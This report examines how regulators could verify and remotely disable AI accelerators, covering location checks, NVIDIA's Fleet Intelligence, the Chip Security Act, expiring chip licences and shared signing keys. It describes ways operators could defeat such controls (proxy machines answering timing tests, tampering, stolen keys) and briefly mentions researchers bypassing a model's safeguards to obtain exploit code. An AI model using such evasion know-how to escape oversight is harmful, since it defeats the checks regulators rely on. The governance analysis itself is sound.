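Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the distance limit from each one. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs. Measurements from 168 points around the world placed an NVIDIA B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the B200 within 79 km of the nearest measuring point. Results were much less precise when the nearest point was far away. For a machine said to be in Sofia, the tightest limit was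 a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

The method fails if someone has copied the key off the chip, because a laptop in Singapore with that copy would answer quickly wherever the chip was.

Alpay and Alpay identify each GPU without vendor keys, using tiny, stable differences in how long its parts take to read from memory. They argue that this stops another machine nearby from answering in its place. That seems too optimistic if the operator controls the network. One full set of memory timings took about 2.5 seconds on the B200, which is more than enough time for a signal to go round the world. A nearby computer could answer the fast network test while a distant GPU supplied the memory timings. The researchers say their method suits cooperative hosts and isn't tamper-proof.

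Location checks are more useful for export controls than for the medical audit. Even with a limit of 44 km, they can't distinguish two buildings in the same city. A landmark server can also contact only chips that someone has registered and connected, so it gets no response from chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

### What NVIDIA's tracking software reports

NVIDIA already offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that gives owners an inventory of their GPUs. The owner installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, faults, and the state of the network and the host computer, and sends it to the company's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public.

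The agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU. An NVIDIA service compares these with reference values and returns a pass or fail, daily or when the owner asks. Fleet Intelligence supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but doesn't attest them.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies which chips the providers have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check the chips are still there.

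The agent could help an auditor, particularly if its utilisation data showed activity at times when the company had declared none. But it runs on the company's own server, so its data is less trustworthy than a reading from the auditor's own meter. The signed measurements don't identify the model, and the company could leave the agent off the undeclared 65th server. Coverage is also still small compared with the nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone, by one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

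### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would make checks of this kind a legal requirement for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allows several methods:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips;
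- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can establish location with significant confidence.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a working method, up from 180 days in the original. Exporters would also have to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a buyer might have time to move the evidence.

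The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately agreed they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible in general, but it doesn't prove that signal-delay checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

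Some opponents thought 180 days was far too short, since a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years. Supporters reply that the necessary key is already in NVIDIA's processors and that a software update would be enough. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that this could take as little as six months.

The expected cost depends on the landmark servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers instead of new ones, as one demonstration with H100s did, might explain much of the difference. Both estimates are small compared with the price of the chips.

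The industry's commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to the American government and buy from Huawei instead. NVIDIA has also warned against back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids these. That overstates the text it quotes, which says only that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch, so a company could still add one voluntarily.

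FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* reports that the House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the act becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027.

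The law would cover only exported chips and wouldn't check what they run. Its most useful provision for the medical company's auditor may be one that would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. If the company operated abroad, that record could show how many accelerators it should have.

### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can reveal undeclared servers without depending on the hardware. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a report from a declared server, but an electrician could still tell the auditor about an undeclared one. These sources can also expose attempts to tamper with the hardware, since someone has to do the tampering.

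They work best when many people know the secret. GPT-4's published credits list 287 contributors, and Gemini's list 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%. The medical company might need only three people to run its hidden server, which would lower the chance to about 3%. In practice, the company would also choose people it trusted.

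A good whistleblower programme makes reporting safe. The company may be watching its employees' computers and phones, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it be required to send many of them regularly to an office that the auditor controls. When many employees go, the company can't tell from the visits who reported something. The auditor can also show employees the relevant parts of the company's declaration. A technician who installed 65 servers may not know that one is illegal, but would notice that the declaration lists 64.

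Financial rewards can also encourage people to report violations. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate American bill, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. It would give people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. The bill would also ban retaliation and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

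In interviews, the auditor questions people who haven't chosen to come forward. It could ask the electrician, the network engineer and the purchasing manager separately how many servers the company has. If they all lied, they would have to keep their stories consistent on the details of power, cabling and invoices. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

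Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared machines and work without the operator's cooperation, by intercepting messages, breaking into computers and recruiting informants. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. A medical regulator is unlikely to get this kind of help with one company. Between rival states, intelligence may be the most readily available check, though an agency that won't reveal its sources may struggle to convince anyone else. A state under audit can also limit a secret to a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. That group could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

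## Disabling a system that fails the check

Suppose the auditor finds that the medical company is still running version 2.0, which gives dangerous doses for small children, after the regulator has withdrawn it. The regulator now has to stop 512 accelerators that belong to somebody else. It could:

1. order the company to stop;
2. withhold a cryptographic key that the service needs;
3. let the chips' usage licences run out, so that the chips stop or slow down;
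4. rely on off-switches built into the chips' circuits.

Legal orders need the company's full cooperation, while built-in off-switches need hardly any. The methods that need the least cooperation are also the least developed. Governments already issue legal orders, but in April 2026 Ansari rated built-in off-switches as still needing research and development.

### An order that the company carries out itself

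A legal order can disable a system within hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter about the models from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government told it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

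The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new filter, so an auditor would have needed a new reference value for it.

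The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Anthropic is an American company with a large business to protect, and it could switch the models off centrally. Its customers could see that the models were no longer available on the public service, but not whether Anthropic was still using them internally.

The medical regulator could send a similar order, much as the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model under the AI Act. It would have to check that the company had obeyed, for example by looking for a fall in the servers' power draw. If the company refused, inspectors with a warrant could disconnect the electricity. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the proposal for chips that stop by default, accepts that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method. But inspectors must first find the servers, and a state operator can keep them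 out of the building.

### Withholding a key

If a server must pass attestation to get the key to its encrypted weights, the regulator can tell the key service to refuse. This stops the company from starting the model again, but a server already running has readable weights in memory and may not need the key for months. To stop that server too, the approved software would have to request permission again every few hours and erase the weights if it got no answer. The company couldn't remove that rule without changing the software's measurement.

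The medical model's weights are public, so the regulator can't withhold them and would instead withhold the key that signs the model's answers. Hospitals' software would then reject the answers, but the accelerators would keep running, and a private client who didn't care about signatures could still use them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version for secret models. Special hardware would encrypt the weights before they left a chip, so that only approved chips with the required safeguards could read them. The same hardware could also prevent a developer from revoking another state's access to a model. That would reassure a state that feared being cut off, but a regulator could not withdraw the model either. The parties would have to decide at the start whether access could be revoked.

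### Why permission has to expire

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Trains use the same principle in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. If the regulator instead sent each chip a signed "stop" message, the company, which controls the network, could block the message or unplug the cable, and the chip would keep running.

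If the chips need a licence that expires, the company can't keep them running by blocking messages, because they stop when the next licence doesn't arrive. The regulator can disable them by withholding that licence, even if it can't locate them, provided that they contain the licensing mechanism.

The regulator can also make the licence depend on the audit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests issuing new licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips followed the rules. The medical company would then have to prove every week that it was running the approved version, and refusing to provide evidence would stop the service just as failing the check would.

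### Licences checked by the chip's firmware

The simplest design of this kind is offline licensing, in which the chip can check a licence without an internet connection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, trace it to two works from 2024. Kulp and other researchers proposed licensing for AI governance, and James Petrie worked out a specific design. For one of the medical company's accelerators, it would work as follows:

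1. The regulator writes a licence containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an amount of computing work, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The company delivers the licence to the chip, over a network or on a storage device.
3. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which it holds in protected memory.
4. It checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used.
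5. A meter in the chip counts the work it does. When the licensed amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

The signature prevents the company from writing its own licences. The identity number prevents it from using one licence on all 512 chips, and the rising licence number prevents it from reusing an old licence.

The meter could measure arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy use or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Petrie favoured clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues note that using several meters would make tampering even harder.

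Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an AI chip without a licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Parts of this idea have a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. At 1% performance, the company's 512 accelerators would do the work of about five. If everything slowed down equally, an answer that normally takes 5 seconds would take more than 8 minutes, which would end the patient service but might not bother someone running a job overnight.

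Petrie and Aarne think firmware updates could add licensing to some existing chips. The chip would have to accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer and refuse to return to an older version. Otherwise, the company could reinstall firmware that needed no licence. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, and someone would have to make sure that the company installed the update. An engineer with physical access may also be able to make a chip that lacks the right protection accept unsigned firmware.

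### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware check happens in one place, so an attacker has to defeat it only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which Petrie published in September 2025, spreads the check over thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that does addition or directs data, and each needs its own licence:

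1. The block generates a nonce with its own random number generator.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a separate licence for each nonce.
4. Each block checks its licence with a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it permits. At zero, it stops its part of the chip.

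The nonce prevents old licences from being reused, as the rising licence number does in the firmware design. It is 128 bits long, so an old licence has practically no chance of matching a new request. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. The share of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would be

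10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

This design exists only on paper, and no manufacturer sells a chip that contains it. Building one would need substantial help from a leading chip designer, and a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

The large number of blocks is meant to make it hard for an attacker to disable them all without damaging the chip. If a form of tampering disabled a block cleanly 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruined the circuit beside it, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks without damage would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A design mistake could affect every block at once, so Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none.

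The blocks in the main design also contain no secret for the company to steal. TEE.fail exposed secrets in the operator's own machine, but here the secret signing key stays with the regulator. Each block holds a public key, which the company could read but could not use to sign a licence.

The amount of communication could be a problem in secure data centres. With 10,000 blocks in each accelerator, one renewal for the medical company would involve 5.12 million licences. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces takes about 10 kB, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would take 160 kB per chip. That is a small file, but an operator with secret weights may worry that a malicious chip could hide stolen data among the random numbers.

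None of this shows the regulator what software the chip runs. Withholding a licence would also stop any harmless work on the same accelerator, such as scheduling appointments. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

### A guard in a sealed case

FlexHEG, the sealed design that erases its secrets when someone breaks in, places a guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside. This processor can inspect the instructions and data that pass in either direction, so it could require a licence only for certain work, such as a very large training run, or allow a model to run only with its safety filter.

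For the medical company, the rule might allow versions 1.9 and 2.1 but block version 2.0. Petrie and colleagues would let authorised parties update the rules, and a device with expired rules would either stop or fall back to a basic set. The guarantee processor would have to recognise the approved software reliably, which is harder than counting operations.

Ansari points out that the embedded blocks are spread over the chip with no single protective boundary around them, whereas flexHEG puts everything inside one enclosure. A single enclosure is easier to strengthen, but if it fails, everything inside is exposed. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

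Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure than auditing does. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident hardware sufficient for checking past work, because an operator that wants to avoid exposure won't tamper with it if inspectors would notice the damage. That won't deter an operator that has decided to break the rules openly, so for enforcement the enclosure has to detect the intrusion and disable the chip before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor.

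### How long a withdrawn system keeps running

A licence can't stop a chip until the permission already issued has run out. Suppose each accelerator receives a seven-day licence on Monday morning, and the regulator withdraws version 2.0 on Wednesday morning, two days later. If the company defies the order, its chips can keep working until the following Monday:

512 accelerators × (7 − 2) days × 24 hours = 61,440 accelerator-hours.

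If the service handles 100,000 questions a day, patients could receive another 500,000 answers from the withdrawn version.

The delay could be longer if the licence counts operations rather than days. A chip with five days of full-speed work left could run for ten days at half speed, or fifty days at a tenth of its speed. To enforce a fixed date, the chip needs a clock that the operator can't change, which is why Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among flexHEG's requirements.

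A shorter licence reduces the delay but makes the service more fragile. The chip can't distinguish a regulator that refuses to renew the licence from a regulator whose network has failed. Every hour that the service can survive without the regulator is therefore also an hour that a defiant company can keep running. If the chips renew their licences every *r* hours, and each renewal restores a full *L* hours of use, then

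shortest outage that could stop the service = *L* − *r*,

longest delay after a withdrawal = *L*.

For the medical company, with fixed expiry times, this gives:

| Licence length and renewal | Outage the service is sure to survive | Longest delay after a withdrawal | Accelerator-hours in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, renewed hourly | 5 hours | 6 hours | 3,072 |
| 2 days, renewed daily | 1 day | 2 days | 24,576 |
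| 7 days, renewed daily | 6 days | 7 days | 86,016 |
| 30 days, renewed daily | 29 days | 30 days | 368,640 |

Frequent renewal keeps more time on a licence in case the network fails. A seven-day licence that the company renews weekly might have an hour left when the network fails, whereas one renewed daily will have at least six days left.

A six-hour licence is probably too short for a service that doctors depend on, because a cyberattack on the regulator could stop every licensed hospital system in the country within hours. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. A power cut would still be a problem, because every accelerator would restart with an allowance of zero. The company's 512 chips would then need new licences before the system could run again, even if the company had just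 renewed the old ones.

The regulator could keep emergency licences ready, but only if it could predict the nonces. One of Petrie's alternative blocks makes them predictable by combining the block's identity number with a counter. Someone other than the company would have to hold the emergency licences, because the company could otherwise use them to keep operating after a withdrawal.

The service could also switch to a safer model instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline set of permitted work that needs no current licence, and the regulator could include version 1.9, an older medical model with a good record. Permanent permission would keep this fallback available, but if version 1.9 later turned out to have its own dosing fault, the regulator couldn't reliably make the chips stop accepting it. A separate licence lasting several months would be safer.

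A seven-day licence seems reasonable for an ordinary company, because most companies would obey the legal order on the first day and the licence would matter only for those that didn't. The regulator could issue two-day licences to a company that had already ignored an order. For a state, even a six-hour licence might be too long if the system could do serious damage in that time.

### What can defeat each method

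Tampering is only one of the ways around these controls. The company could also use stolen signing keys, chips made before the controls existed, or a copy of the weights that nobody has locked:

| Method | Tampering with the chip | Stolen signing keys | Older chips | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Makes no difference | Make no difference | Must stop too, if the order covers them | Must stay unused, if the order covers them |
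| Withheld key | May reveal the key or the weights | A stolen attestation key can make a false report pass | Fail the check, but can run an unlocked copy | Defeat the method |
| Firmware licence | May bypass the check or the meter | Allow unlimited licences | Need an update that the owner may refuse | Run on any chip without the control |
| Embedded off-switch | Has to succeed across thousands of blocks | Allow unlimited licences | Never gain the control | Run on any chip without the control |
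| FlexHEG | Should erase secrets, and can disable the chip | Could authorise false licences or rules | Might accept an added device | Run on any chip without the control |

Anyone who stole the regulator's licence-signing key could keep every chip running without touching any of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping such keys in specialised security devices, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several organisations to sign each licence. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, nobody could renew any licence and the chips would stop permanently. The regulator would therefore need backups in several places, but thieves could target each of them.

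Manufacturers could also build in a weakness, perhaps under pressure from a state. The proposed defence is to examine the design and then take apart a random sample of finished chips. Independent auditors would have to choose the sample, for the same reason that they would choose which of the company's servers to inspect.

Older chips are a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The medical company doesn't need the most advanced chips, so it could serve its model on old accelerators for years longer. Eight of them would be enough for the private client. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG can realistically govern only the most advanced AI.

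Some existing servers might accept an added guard. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the part that connects an accelerator to the network with a version that also enforces the rules. The replacement might not require the chip manufacturer's help, but an attacker could separate an added part from the accelerator more easily than a built-in one.

If the weights have been copied, withdrawing keys can fail even when the hardware works perfectly, because the regulator can then only try to control the chips that could run the copy. In the medical case, the regulator could shut down all 512 declared accelerators and still not stop the undeclared 65th server.

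### Who gets to hold the switch

Foreign buyers have a strong reason to distrust chips that another government can stop. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. The following month, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments could use them.

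The denial concerned the chips NVIDIA was selling, and the licensing proposals concern what regulators might require later. But a buyer can't treat the two as completely separate, because if a signed firmware update can add a licence requirement, the company that signs updates already has some of the power the buyer fears. The buyer could refuse the update, but it would then miss security fixes delivered the same way.

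Reber's security argument has some force. A shared signing key would be a very attractive target, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals that had broken no rules. Supporters of licensing can reply that their designs are public, unlike a hidden back door. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be open source so that buyers can inspect it. They would also keep the part that destroys secrets after tampering separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but whoever issued the licences could still stop the chip.

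Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever held the power would have leverage over other countries. The June 2026 order shows why those countries might worry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for chip sales to particular customers, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

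Some observers also suspected a political motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". None of this proves the security concern was false. Anthropic at least received a letter it could dispute in public, whereas if every accelerator needed an American licence, officials could stop a foreign data centre by not replying to its next request.

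Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. For chip licences, that process might include published reasons, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Appeals would have to be quick, because a company with a two-day licence could be offline long before a court heard its case.

### Sharing the keys

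Several governments could share control, so that no single one could decide alone. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority, or from all of them. The choice also determines who can stop the chips, because a government stops them by refusing to sign. With five governments, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
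|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five governments to sign for a system to keep running gives the best protection against theft, but it also lets any one of them shut the system down. If only one signature is required, operators are protected from political pressure, but a single friendly government could keep a dangerous system running. Requiring three of five is a compromise between these risks, and it lets the system keep running when two governments are unreachable. If each were unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were unreachable at once would be about 1 in 100,000.

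In practice, the risks of keyholders refusing wouldn't be independent, because three allies might refuse together. Two rival blocs would probably argue for a long time about who got the fifth key. Ansari found no prototype of shared control, even for approving large training runs, and lists unresolved questions such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond.

Petrie and colleagues propose that rival states make binding commitments instead of giving each other an off switch. Each state would lock its own chips into agreed rules for a fixed period and could not cancel early. The other state could verify the commitment. Both would renew well before the period ended, so a failure to renew would give warning that one of them planned to leave. The two states could begin with a small share of their chips and take turns adding more, which would limit the loss if either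 backed out.

### A licensing bill in Congress

The Chip Security Act would help officials find exported chips but wouldn't let them disable any. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, co-sponsored that bill. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster said in November 2026 that the next step would be a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

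Foster had a version of this idea by May 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that he wanted to stop chips from starting without a proper export licence. The article described this as much harder to build than location reporting. Foster planned to discuss how to do it with chip makers.

If a bill required a chip to verify its licence only when it went online, a smuggler could keep the chip offline. If it required the check only at start-up, an operator could leave the chip running. Petrie's designs avoid both problems because the licence runs out while the chip is working. A bill based on them would also have to specify who signs the licences, how long they last and whether hospitals get a fallback. It would not affect chips already sold unless it required their owners to install new firmware.
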